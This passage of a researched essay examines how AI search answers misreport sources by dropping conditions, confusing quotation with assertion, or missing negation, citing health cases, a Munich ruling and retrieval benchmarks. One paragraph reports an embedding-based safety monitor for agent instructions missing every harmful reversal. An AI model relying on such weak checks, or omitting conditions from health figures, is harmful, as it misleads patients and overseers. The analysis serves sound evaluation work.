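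This is a fair description of the June query, since McMillen surely wasn't looking for cooking advice. It fits the original query much less well, because cheese does slide off pizza and someone could ask about it in earnest. Sarkar allows that people who don't know the joke may be misled, especially when an answer is less obviously absurd. An answer in June could easily have served both kinds of user by saying that pizza needs no glue and reporting, as a mistake, that Google's AI had once recommended an eighth of a cup.

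Sarkar is more convincing about what these examples can prove. They don't show how often AI Overviews were wrong, but they are useful because reporters traced them to a source, so readers can see which part of its framing the answer left out.

### Testing whether models confuse use and mention

Moderators of online forums know this confusion from cases where someone quotes a false claim to refute it and an automatic filter flags both posts. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often that happens in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They paired hateful or false posts with replies that opposed them. One reply repeats the false claim that the COVID vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy", then explains that the vaccine doesn't interact with genes. The replies often borrowed wording from the posts. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words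 shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the best of them, mistook mention for use in 23.44 percent of the replies to misinformation and 20.00 percent of the replies to hate speech. It rarely made the opposite mistake (3.89 and 4.44 percent). Mistaking mention for use is the worrying error for search, because a system that reads a refutation as an assertion could repeat the refuted claim as fact. GPT-3.5 leaned the other way on misinformation, mistaking mention for use only 8.05 percent of the time and use for mention 49.76 percent of the time.

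The models then had to flag misinformation and hate speech, as a moderator would. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.21 percent of the replies that corrected misinformation. An older fake-news classifier flagged 97.93 percent of them, presumably because it was reacting to little besides the topic. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78 percent of replies when it had misjudged whether they used the harmful language or only mentioned it, compared with 4.54 percent when it had judged correctly.

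GPT-4 did better with corrections that contained words like "fake", "lying" and "misleading", and worse with polite ones that said "please". That's unfortunate, because hospitals and safety organizations don't usually use such accusatory language.

Quotation marks, the standard sign of a mention, didn't help GPT-4 either. It wrongly flagged 25.00 percent of the misinformation replies that contained them and 9.84 percent of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that people quote word for word when the language is especially harsh. Judging from the percentages, only about 20 of these replies had quotation marks, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

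GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer posts when the researchers explained the distinction, gave it a few examples and asked it to reason step by step. The rate of wrong flags fell from 10.21 to 4.18 percent for misinformation and from 8.89 to 1.55 percent for hate speech. However, the share of false posts it caught also fell slightly, from 91.98 to 89.57 percent.

All of this concerns moderation, where the error removes a useful correction, whereas in search it would present a false claim as an answer. In the experiment, a strong model of its day often confused reporting a claim with making it when asked directly, and instructions fixed a good part of the problem. The experiment didn't measure how often this confusion reached search answers.

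### Sarcastic passages in RAG

*Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models answer questions from sarcastic passages. The researchers took a standard set of questions and the Wikipedia passages that a retriever had found for them, and had language models rewrite the passages sarcastically in two ways. One version kept the facts. For the other, a model first changed the facts, including the correct answer if the passage contained it, and then added the sarcasm. Four language models answered the questions from ten passages each. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers with the original passages, and how many points it gained or lost with the changed passages.

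| Model | Original passages (percent correct) | All passages sarcastic but true | False sarcastic passages placed before the true ones | False sarcastic passages mixed into the searchable collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.6 | −0.2 | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Llama2-70B | 50.9 | −2.0 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-8B | 46.3 | no change | −5.9 | −5.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 46.4 | +0.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 |

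Sarcasm alone had almost no effect on scores. The largest drop was 2.0 points, and Mistral-Large gained slightly. The false sarcastic passages lowered scores by 2.0 to 5.9 points. The table has no column for the same false statements in a neutral tone, so we can't tell whether the models missed the sarcasm or were misled by the false statements themselves.

The researchers tried telling the models to pay attention to connotation and labeling each passage as sarcastic or not. This raised Llama2-7B's score from 41.4 to 48.2 percent in the hardest condition. But it lowered Llama2-70B's scores in all four conditions, by 2.0 to 3.3 points, and changed the Mistral scores by little more than a point at most. The evidence for this remedy is more mixed than the paper's averages suggest.

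In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) also trained a model to rewrite passages in a neutral tone before passing them to the reader. This improved accuracy by 2.8 points on average when the sarcastic passages were true, but made almost no difference when some of them were false. That makes sense, since a neutral tone removes a distraction from a true passage but a warning sign from a false one.

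Probably none of this would have caught the glue comment, which has no sarcastic tone to detect or neutralize. Readers who get the joke do so because they know glue isn't food. The passages were also artificial. Crowdworkers rated the rewritten texts an average of 3.22 out of 5 for conveying the intended tone, across sarcasm and ten other tones such as anger and fear.

### What newer models do

Both experiments used models now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated either one on the leading models of late 2026. Related tests provide partial evidence.

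Models still turned reports into assertions in 2025. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how language models answer questions about documents, found that their typical error was overinterpretation and that they seldom invented facts. Answers presented one person's concerns, quoted in a news article, as the model's own statements. Even answers with a hedge like "is seen as" left out who held the view. A journalist who receives such an answer can't judge whether the original speaker was trustworthy.

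By 2026 most models gave a report slightly less weight than a fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was, gave them one new sentence, and asked again. For instance, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the new sentence either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". Across 15 set-ups, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, new information moved the estimates in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points. In 13 of the set-ups, the hearsay version moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less.

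That discount may or may not be large enough. An anonymous remark is still some evidence, and Jhang doesn't say how far the estimates should have moved. A cautionary source also differs from his case, because its author rejects the claim outright.

In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) offers more encouraging evidence, which came from his own mistake. He had three AI agents plan a trip together and gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the rate of false statements seemed to rise from 0.289 to 0.554, and he concluded that the error was spreading. But the scoring model had instructions to count every statement that conflicted with the facts. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon although the task said Barcelona, the model counted that as an error about the destination.

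Rodrigues then used three other models to check whether each message asserted a destination or attributed it to someone else. None of the 50 messages from the misinformed agent's teammates asserted the wrong destination. Forty-nine attributed it to someone else, and one gave the correct destination. He withdrew his original claim. These agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. With an older Llama model, 2 of 40 messages asserted the wrong destination.

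So even a small recent model can distinguish use from mention very reliably, at least under favorable conditions. The agents' prompts told them to flag discrepancies, and they could see the true destination. An AI Overview that draws on a single misleading page has neither advantage. The new labels also come from language models, and no human has checked them yet. The case still shows a risk in measuring errors in AI answers automatically, because a checker that ignores attribution would penalize an answer for refuting a false claim.

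Satire remains difficult for small models, and simple labels don't seem to solve the problem. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) tested how well models could explain the jokes in satirical news from Australia and the United States and identify their targets, which are usually real events. In one variant, another model first labeled each sentence, marking some as exaggerated. With an ordinary prompt, the labels slightly improved the explanations, but the models got worse at naming the target in 14 of 16 comparisons. The "exaggerated" label apparently led them to ignore sentences, even ones that referred to the real event.

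## Google's 2026 health answers and true figures shown without their conditions

The normal range for a blood test may be correct for some patients and wrong for the one who is asking. Most people would hesitate before putting glue on a pizza, but they have no such reason to doubt a pair of numbers.

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into AI Overviews about health, a subject for which Google had already added restrictions after the errors of May 2024. One of the searches was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to the Guardian's follow-up story, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, the answer gave a long list of figures with little explanation and took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts said its ranges could differ drastically from what was really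 normal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory's upper limit for a liver enzyme is 35 for men and 25 for women. An answer that gives only 35 as the normal limit would make a woman's result of 30 look normal, when it is above the limit for women and she should discuss it with her doctor.

Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out two further problems. A "liver function test" is a collection of blood tests, and the bold list made it easy to miss that the figures might not apply to the reader's own test. The answer also left out the warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Without that warning, someone with normal results might wrongly skip a follow-up appointment, even if every figure was right for them.

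Another AI Overview in the investigation included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. According to experts, this is the opposite of what these patients need. They usually have to eat plenty of calories, including fat, to keep their weight up during treatment.

### Lost conditions and plain errors

A rough way to tell a missing condition from an error is to try adding words to the answer. If "for men" or "at this laboratory" would make a liver test's normal range correct, the answer lacks a condition. If no added words would make it correct, the answer is wrong. The source page may have lacked the condition too, in which case Google's system didn't drop it.

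The diet advice is harder to classify because we don't know which passage the AI Overview used. Doctors sometimes recommend less fat to people with other diseases of the pancreas, such as pancreatitis. If the AI Overview drew on a page about one of those diseases, it gave cancer patients advice meant for other people, when most cancer patients need to eat more. But the model could also have made the advice up or relied on a bad page.

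Google disputed much of the investigation, saying that many of the examples it received were incomplete screenshots and that, from what it could see, the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. In Gizmodo's *Google pulls some health-related AI Overviews*, a spokesperson added that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances.

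The point about screenshots is fair, because a screenshot can cut off a condition just as a snippet can. If an AI Overview listed separate ranges for women further down, a screenshot of its top half would misrepresent it. The reporters were also looking for bad answers, so their examples don't show how common such answers are, and Google may well be right that the vast majority of its health answers are accurate.

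The clinicians' finding doesn't show that the answer was safe, though, because a range that is correct for adult men is "not inaccurate" but can still mislead a woman who reads it. The clinicians and the Guardian's experts could have agreed about every number on the list and still disagreed about safety.

### Removing answers one query at a time

After the investigation, Google stopped showing AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about "liver function tests". The Guardian still got AI Overviews when it tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Several hours after the Guardian reported this, TechCrunch found that those were gone too, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

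Google said that it doesn't comment on individual removals and that it makes "broad improvements" where AI Overviews miss some context. From outside, it looks more like Google blocked particular phrases and then blocked a few more that a journalist found. The later removal may have covered the whole topic, but people can ask about liver tests in so many ways that nobody outside Google can check this by trying a handful of queries.

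Some of the other answers stayed up, including ones about cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". Google again justified keeping them by saying that they linked to well-known sources and told people when it was important to seek expert advice.

Removal at least stops the bad answer, but the question about liver tests has a good short answer that would suit everyone: ranges differ between laboratories and patients, so patients should compare their result with the range printed on their own report and ask their doctor what it means. A search system probably rates that answer as less helpful because it gives no numbers in response to a question about numbers.

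### Where the health disclaimer appears

Google defended AI Overviews partly on the grounds that they tell people to consult a professional. In February 2026 the Guardian looked at where they do this. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that no disclaimer appeared when users first saw the medical advice. They had to click "Show more" and read to the very end to find, in smaller and lighter type, that the answer was "for informational purposes only" and might include mistakes.

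This also weakens the complaint about incomplete screenshots. Someone who doesn't click "Show more" sees an incomplete answer too.

Google didn't deny these points about the layout, but replied that AI Overviews often recommend medical attention in the text itself, "when appropriate". The evidence on that is mixed. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers to 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in only 11 percent of AI Overviews and 7 percent of featured snippets. But *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested 413 questions that described possible emergencies and found that 94.9 percent of AI Overviews referred the person to care with appropriate urgency. Perhaps Google's system is good at recognizing emergencies and leaves the advice out of more ordinary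 answers. Google may also have improved its answers in the year or so between the two studies.

Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wants the disclaimer at the top, in the same size type as the rest. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, argues that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to think more critically. Both suggestions seem sensible and easy to adopt, but the same disclaimer would appear above good and bad answers. A woman who reads the men's limit would learn that AI can make mistakes, but not that she needs the limit for women. A line such as "these ranges are for adult men" would help her more than any general disclaimer, but the system would have to keep that condition in order to write it.

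### Twin rates from fertility clinics

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) gives two examples from searches that Glassman made herself. In one, she asked Google for the probability of fraternal twins by maternal age. Google's experimental AI answer listed rates of 5.1 to 6.9 percent for women in age brackets over 35. The source page gave these rates only for women who had used assisted reproductive technology, such as in vitro fertilization, so they don't apply to pregnancy in general. Fertility clinics often transferred several embryos at once, which produces many more twins than natural conception does.

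The answer had also left out the rate for women under 35. On the page, that rate was higher than any of the others, so among these patients the chance of twins didn't rise with age at all. Anyone who saw it would have realized that something was odd. Without it, as the paper explains, a reader fills the gap with her own expectation, which is probably a much lower number, and may not notice that she is doing so. The figures then seem to confirm that twins become more common with age. (That is true of natural pregnancies, but these figures aren't evidence for it.)

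Glassman found the rates surprisingly high, but it reassured her that the answer looked well cited and that another box on the results page, "People Also Ask", gave percentages in the same range. These were the same percentages, taken from the same website. The second box quoted an unbroken excerpt from the page, but it left out the condition just as the AI-written answer had.

She discovered the problem only because she clicked through to the source, where her browser scrolled to the quoted figures and highlighted them. The missing row and the explanation about fertility treatment were next to those figures. If the explanation had been at the top of a long page, the browser could have scrolled past it without her seeing it.

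### Two folate doses

Her other search was for the daily amount of folate during pregnancy. Google showed extracts from two pages, one giving 400 micrograms and the other 4,000. The standard US recommendation is 400 micrograms of folic acid a day. The higher dose is wrong for most pregnancies, but doctors prescribe it when the baby has a raised risk of a neural tube defect, a serious malformation of the brain or spine.

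Both extracts had lost a condition. The page with the higher dose limited it to high-risk pregnancies. The other page was describing a recommendation from 1992, and from the text around the figure alone a reader couldn't have known whether it still applied. (It does.)

This time, Glassman noticed that the doses in the search results differed tenfold, so she opened both pages and learned that some pregnancies need a different dose, which she hadn't known to ask about. The twin figures came from a single page and agreed with each other, so she had no reason to look further. Her experience is a point in favor of showing two extracts side by side, as Google considered doing in 2018. A language model that reads both pages and writes one answer might explain the difference, which would be better still, but it might also give only one of the doses, and the reader wouldn't see that the pages differ.

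### Why readers don't notice omissions

Guidelines for designing AI products usually recommend letting users easily dismiss or correct a bad result. Glassman and colleagues object that people can only correct what they notice. They compare omissions with the errors of a spam filter. Users can see and delete junk that the filter lets through, but they don't know to look for a real message that it hides. In the same way, they don't know to look for a condition that an answer leaves out.

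To find out what a summary has left out, a reader would have to read the source, and then the summary has saved no time. A second AI system could look for omissions, but it can also be confidently wrong, so someone would have to check its work too. Google's feedback link is of little use here because people don't report errors they haven't noticed, so the company can't use those errors to improve its system.

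Readers can sometimes notice that text is missing because a trace of it survives. The folate doses contradicted each other, and in the 2021 seizure snippet, the parenthesis about tooth and jaw injuries was a clue that putting something in the person's mouth was dangerous. There is no such trace when a woman who needs the women's liver range is shown the men's.

### Dimming text instead of removing it

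Glassman and colleagues propose that software keep the whole original text on the screen and make the less important words paler. Gu built a version of this, called grammar-preserving text saliency modulation. A language model repeatedly shortens each sentence by removing words, and each shortened version must be grammatical and keep the core meaning. The words that remain after the last round appear in black. The others appear in gray, with those removed earlier shown paler, but even the palest are legible.

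A model shortening the sentence "If you are a student, you can borrow twenty books at a time" might remove "at a time" and then "If you are a student", leaving "you can borrow twenty books" in black. As a summary, this would be wrong for everyone except students, since other people can borrow only five. With dimming, the same bad choice does much less damage, because the condition is still there in gray, directly before the words it limits, and a reader can see it at a glance.

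In user studies, people answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately with this display than with ordinary text. Earlier versions let readers hide the palest words, but the designers dropped that option because readers couldn't notice words that the software had wrongly hidden.

It's hard to see how this appealing idea could replace an AI Overview. It works on one document and takes up as much room as that document, whereas an AI Overview typically cites eight pages. A voice assistant couldn't use it. It also leaves the text in place, so a condition in the introduction would still be far from the figure it applies to. The user studies measured general comprehension, and people in a hurry who read only the black words might still miss a gray "if".

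A search engine could still use part of the idea in its snippets by showing the chosen passage in black and its heading and neighboring lines in gray. For the twin rates, the snippet would have included one more row of figures and a line about fertility treatment.

### How common are these faults?

Two searches by one researcher and a newspaper's examples can't show how often answers drop conditions. In the largest audit of AI Overviews so far, Xu and colleagues found that 11.0 percent of claims lacked consistent support from the cited pages.

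They took their queries from Google Trends, which lists currently popular or rising searches, and collected new ones in 19 categories every day for 40 days. Of the 55,393 searches they ran, 13.7 percent produced an AI Overview. More than half of the searches were about sports. Only 278 were about health, and these produced 74 AI Overviews. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, at 94.8 percent, which fits what Google says about taking extra care with health topics. But 74 answers is a small sample, and trending health searches aren't necessarily like the ones people make after getting a test result.

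The language model that split the answers into claims and checked them labeled a claim "omitted" when no cited page mentioned it. The label can be confusing here because a lost condition is the reverse, something that a cited page mentions and the answer leaves out.

The checking seems reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and agreed with 98. About 5.3 percent of claims would still lack support even if the unread social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them.

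This method can sometimes catch a true claim that has lost its condition, but it isn't designed to. The model takes each claim in the answer and looks for support in the pages. It never checks the pages for information the answer should have included. For example, Google's answer left out the twin rate for women under 35, so the model would have had no claim to check.

A claim that has lost its condition could easily pass. One example in the model's instructions is the claim that a Tesla Model 3 starts at $38,990 in the United States. The source gives that price for the rear-wheel-drive version, and the example counts this as clear support. That's reasonable if the rear-wheel-drive version is the cheapest, but it also teaches the model to accept a claim that lacks a qualifier in its source. By the same logic, "the normal limit is 35" would probably pass if the page gave 35 as the limit for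 men, even though the limit for women in the invented example is 25. The instructions require the model to check that each number belongs to the right thing, so it should catch an answer that swaps the limits for men and women, but not necessarily one that mentions neither.

The method also skips advice. The prompt for splitting up an AI Overview tells the model to ignore instructions and recommendations, which aren't checkable facts, and to drop headings. So the audit would probably not have checked the wrong advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, when most of them need the calories. It would also have skipped a list of first-aid errors that looked like instructions.

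The one-in-nine figure therefore says very little about lost conditions, which could be rarer or more common than that.

### Checking answers against physicians' lists

You can only tell that an answer has left something out if you know what it should contain. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations from OpenAI for which physicians wrote lists of criteria in advance. An answer might earn points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and lose points for making a specific dangerous claim.

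In September 2026 the researchers sent 3,611 of these questions to Google and got AI Overviews for 96.4 percent of them. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, graded the Overviews. On a sample that physicians had also graded, the model's grades matched the physicians' grades slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched each other.

| What the researchers measured | AI Overviews included | Result |
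|---|---|---|
| Share of available points for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Share of available points for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Made a wrong or potentially harmful claim that physicians had specifically anticipated | 2,065 | 22.2% |

The answers look far better under the general check than under the specific one. One anticipated error was recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A grader asked only whether an answer contains false statements may not see anything wrong with "every two weeks".

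Missing content accounted for 89 percent of the points that the answers lost for accuracy, and stated errors for 11 percent. This is the best evidence that Google's health answers go wrong mostly by leaving things out. It doesn't mean that four out of five important warnings are missing. The criteria come from a test for chatbots, which tend to write longer answers, and the questions were long, with a median of 31 words. A busy person also might not want everything a physician would put on the list.

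The study also measured omissions against the physicians' criteria, whereas studies of summaries compare a summary with its source. If an AI Overview doesn't mention that a dose is only for high-risk pregnancies, it loses points whether or not the cited page mentioned it. So the result can't show how many of the missing conditions were in the sources.

Agnoli and colleagues checked how well the cited pages supported the answers. They found support for about 56.7 percent of the cited statements, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way, which is much lower than the estimate from Xu and colleagues. Agnoli and colleagues used harder questions, which probably explains part of the gap. They also counted only support from the pages attached to a statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the AI Overview cited.

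More surprisingly, answers with well-supported statements were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria, and AI Overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest. One explanation is that the model often writes from what it learned in training and adds citations afterwards, but the researchers couldn't test this. If it's true, some conditions that seem to have been dropped from the cited pages were never in the text the model worked from, and better handling of source pages wouldn't restore them.

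None of these studies measures harm. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that nobody outside the companies can currently measure it. When someone follows bad advice from an AI system and gets hurt, the only record is on the company's platform, where independent researchers can't see it. Menczer wants regulators and the platforms to make such cases observable. Even then, a patient who skipped an appointment she needed because an AI answer gave her a wrong "normal" range might never connect the harm to that answer.

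### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, a German court, the Regional Court Munich I, held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary. The decision became widely known in June. For certain searches that included the word "scam", the AI Overviews had falsely described the two companies as "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. They had also accused the publisher of running subscription scams and operating under changing names, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026).

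*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found Google's system had confused the two publishers with other companies. The accusations may have been accurate about somebody else, which makes the case a little like advice meant for a different patient, but no missing condition would have made them true of these publishers.

The Munich court's reasoning could matter beyond this case. Earlier German rulings had shielded search engines from direct liability for what their results contained. The court decided that this protection doesn't cover AI Overviews because they are new text and therefore Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court also said people can use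 the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews, which isn't true of ordinary search results. The court rejected the argument that users can check an answer by following the links. Google repeated that argument after the ruling and plans to appeal. The decision is an interim injunction, so it may not last.

The argument about links is most relevant to lost conditions, because Google also relies on it for health answers. But the injunction concerned false statements. If a patient sued over a liver range, Google could reply that the range was true, at least for some people. The court also distinguished AI Overviews from search results that quote their sources directly, so its reasoning might not apply to a featured snippet or the "People Also Ask" box, where Glassman found the fertility-clinic twin rates quoted word for word.

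## Experiments on whether retrieval can tell a claim from its denial

The incidents so far show only finished answers, so outsiders can rarely tell which step went wrong. But researchers can test each step separately, and several groups have tested retrieval. They give a retriever two nearly identical passages that make opposite claims and check which it ranks higher. Most retrievers do badly. It's less clear how much these errors contribute to reversals, because a page that warns against something is often the page a search engine should find.

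### Four ways to score a passage

BM25, the standard word-matching method, scores a passage by adding points for each query word it contains. Rare words add more points, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and longer passages score lower for the same matches. Word order doesn't matter, and a "not" in the passage adds nothing unless the query contains it too.

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system computes one vector for each passage in advance and compares it with the query's vector by cosine similarity:

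$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Comparing vectors is fast enough to search millions of passages, but everything a passage says has to fit into one vector.

Late interaction keeps a separate vector for every word. For each query word $q_i$, the system finds the most similar word $d_j$ in the passage, then adds up these best matches:

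$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j \; q_i\cdot d_j$$

In models like ColBERT, a "not" in the passage counts toward the score only if it is the best match for some word in the query. Weller and colleagues inspected examples from ColBERT, the best known of these models, and found that "not" was never the best match for any query word.

A cross-encoder processes the query and the passage together and computes a single score, so a "not" in one can affect how the model processes the other. The model has to run once for every query-passage pair, which is too slow for a whole index. Search systems therefore use cross-encoders as rerankers, which re-sort the few passages a faster method has fetched.

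### Why a claim and its denial get similar scores

Suppose an embedding had only three values: how much a text is about a museum, how much it is about opening hours, and whether it affirms (1) or denies (−1). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of values, and few have such a clear meaning. The table shows the cosine similarity between two queries and three passages, calculated from invented values.

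| Passage | "Which museum opens on Mondays?" (5, 6, 1) | "Which museum doesn't open on Mondays?" (5, 6, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens on Mondays (6, 5, 1) | 0.984 | 0.952 |
| The same, plus a sentence about the building (7, 4, 1) | 0.938 | 0.907 |
| The museum doesn't open on Mondays (6, 5, −1) | 0.952 | 0.984 |

If the collection contains only the first and third passages, the retriever ranks the correct passage first for both queries, but by only 0.03. Adding a sentence about the building to the first passage lowers its score by more than that, so the denial ranks first for both queries. The embedding does record the negation, but a small change in topic affects the score more.

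Real embeddings can place a sentence closer to its denial than to a near-copy. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence stating that funding "may be available". Adding "very well" after "may" produced a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence produced 0.98.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safety check meant to detect changes in the meaning of an AI agent's instructions. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the old and new wording fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 harmful changes. In one of them, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, but the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

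Frias's tests suggest that good embeddings contain some information about negation, but that ordinary differences in wording obscure it. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word, so a measure that mostly tracks wording will rate the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher in roughly 79 to 90 percent of comparisons. The model in the safety check did no better than chance. These tests used only ten examples per condition, and they compared statements with each other, not questions with passages.

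### NevIR and the nickel coins

The best-known test of negation in retrieval is NevIR, which Weller and colleagues published in 2023. It has 2,556 pairs of documents that differ in a negation, taken from a reading test called CondaQA. The documents average about 113 words, and the two in a pair typically differ by five to ten words. Crowdworkers wrote two queries for each pair, one for each document.

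In one pair, the original document says that stainless steel replaced nickel in coins in the later 20th century, "except in the United States and Canada". The edited document says that steel replaced nickel throughout those two countries and elsewhere in the Americas. The first query is for countries that did *not* replace nickel with iron alloys, and the correct result is the original. The second is for countries that did, and the correct result is the edited version, because the original implies that some countries did but doesn't name any. The example model ranked the original first for both queries, so it got only the first one right.

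A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would achieve that 25 percent of the time. The models that use a single vector per text all scored below 12 percent, and most scored between 5 and 10. The two versions of ColBERT scored 13.0 and 19.7 percent. The best cross-encoder, the large MonoT5-3B, scored 50.6 percent, while the smallest MonoT5 model scored 27.7.

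The usual failure in NevIR is to put the same document first for both queries in a pair. A model that always does this gets one query right in every pair and scores zero, although it's right half the time on single queries. Scores below chance therefore don't mean that these models systematically misread negation. Only a few models often got both queries wrong, which is what you would expect if they had reversed the meaning.

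The scores for word matching are even less informative. A simple method similar to BM25 scored 2 percent, but word matching can only tell the two documents apart by words that appear in just one of them, and Weller and colleagues had forbidden the crowdworkers to use those words.

Three people ranked ten sampled pairs without a mistake, and later work often treats 100 percent as the human score. But *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human review of 76 other NevIR queries, which rated the two passages as equally good for 19 and left four undecided. Where the review favored one passage, it disagreed with the official answer in five of 52 cases. Some of the gap between models and a perfect score may therefore come from faults in the test.

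### How newer models score

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiment, got almost the same results and added newer models. They also tested language models as rerankers, by showing a model both documents and asking it to put them in order of relevance. The table gives the best result of each type, as the percentage of pairs with both queries right.

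| Type of model | Best in 2023 | Best in the 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per text | 11.1 | 39.0 (GritLM-7B) |
| Late interaction | 19.7 | 19.8 (no new models tested) |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6 | 65.2 (a reranker from the company Jina) |
| Language model as reranker | not tested | 77.3 (OpenAI's o3-mini) |

GritLM was an exception among embedding models. OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6 percent, and several others built on language models with seven or eight billion parameters scored below 20 percent. The Jina reranker did well although it's only about a tenth the size of MonoT5-3B, perhaps because its training data contained more negation. The smallest language models were poor rerankers (one scored 11.4 percent), so the method alone doesn't explain the high scores.

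Adding five solved examples to the instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 70.1 to 76.9 percent but lowered that of Mistral-7B, a smaller model, from 46.3 to 39.0. Some of the remaining errors by GPT-4o and o3-mini were understandable. For example, both got wrong a query about whether an event was officially organized, where the documents differed only in whether they mentioned formal or informal exhibitions.

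These models are old, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. But their higher scores could partly reflect memorization, because NevIR has been public since 2023 and may be in the newer models' training data.

### Ranking the pair among other passages

In NevIR, a model compares only two documents, but a search engine has to find them among many others. Bian and colleagues put the 2,081 passages of NevIR's test set into one collection and searched it with a combination of BM25, embeddings and a learned form of word matching.

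The combined search was good at finding the topic, with an average rank of 4.0 for the right passage and 4.2 for its opposite. But it ranked the right passage higher in 52.3 percent of queries, which is close to chance. It got both queries right in only 10.8 percent of pairs.

The researchers then re-sorted the top 20 results. An ordinary cross-encoder raised the share of fully correct pairs to 43.4 percent. Qwen3-14B, a language model that reasons before it answers, raised it to 59.0 percent. It also put the right passage first for 59.2 percent of queries, up from 33.6 percent. Qwen3-14B took about six and a half hours on one graphics card to process roughly 2,800 queries. The cross-encoder needed about six minutes of computation on the same kind of card, though the workloads weren't identical.

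Qwen3 graded each passage from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the passage explicitly met every condition in the query. When it gave the two passages different grades, it graded the right one higher 92 percent of the time. But in 27 percent of queries, even with time to reason, it gave a passage and its opposite the same grade, usually a 4. Perhaps this was partly because it graded the passages separately.

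Bian and colleagues also trained a small ranking model only on pairs of opposite passages. It ranked the right passage above its opposite slightly more often than the combined search did (56.6 percent), but it placed both far down the list, at average positions of 92 and 107. A test with only two documents can't detect that the model got worse at search.

### CoverageBench-Negate and what its 84 percent means

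CoverageBench-Negate, a benchmark from October 2026, seems at first to favor word matching. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it for *Coverage Under Contradiction* from six existing datasets with 284 topics. Each topic has a list of small claims that a full answer should cover, and documents that support them. A language model wrote a contradicting version of each claim, then edited the supporting documents to match. In one example, the statement that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal after an infection became a false statement that it often stays elevated. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

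The researchers compared the scores that BM25 and two modern embedding models gave the two documents in each pair. For each retriever, they used only pairs in which both documents ranked in its top 1,000, so the three retrievers weren't tested on quite the same pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the original scored higher. Edit size is the share of the document's characters that changed.

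| Retriever | Edits under 2 percent | Edits over 25 percent | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9 | 61.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.1 | 60.5 | 56.0 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | 56.3 | 55.2 | 52.2 |

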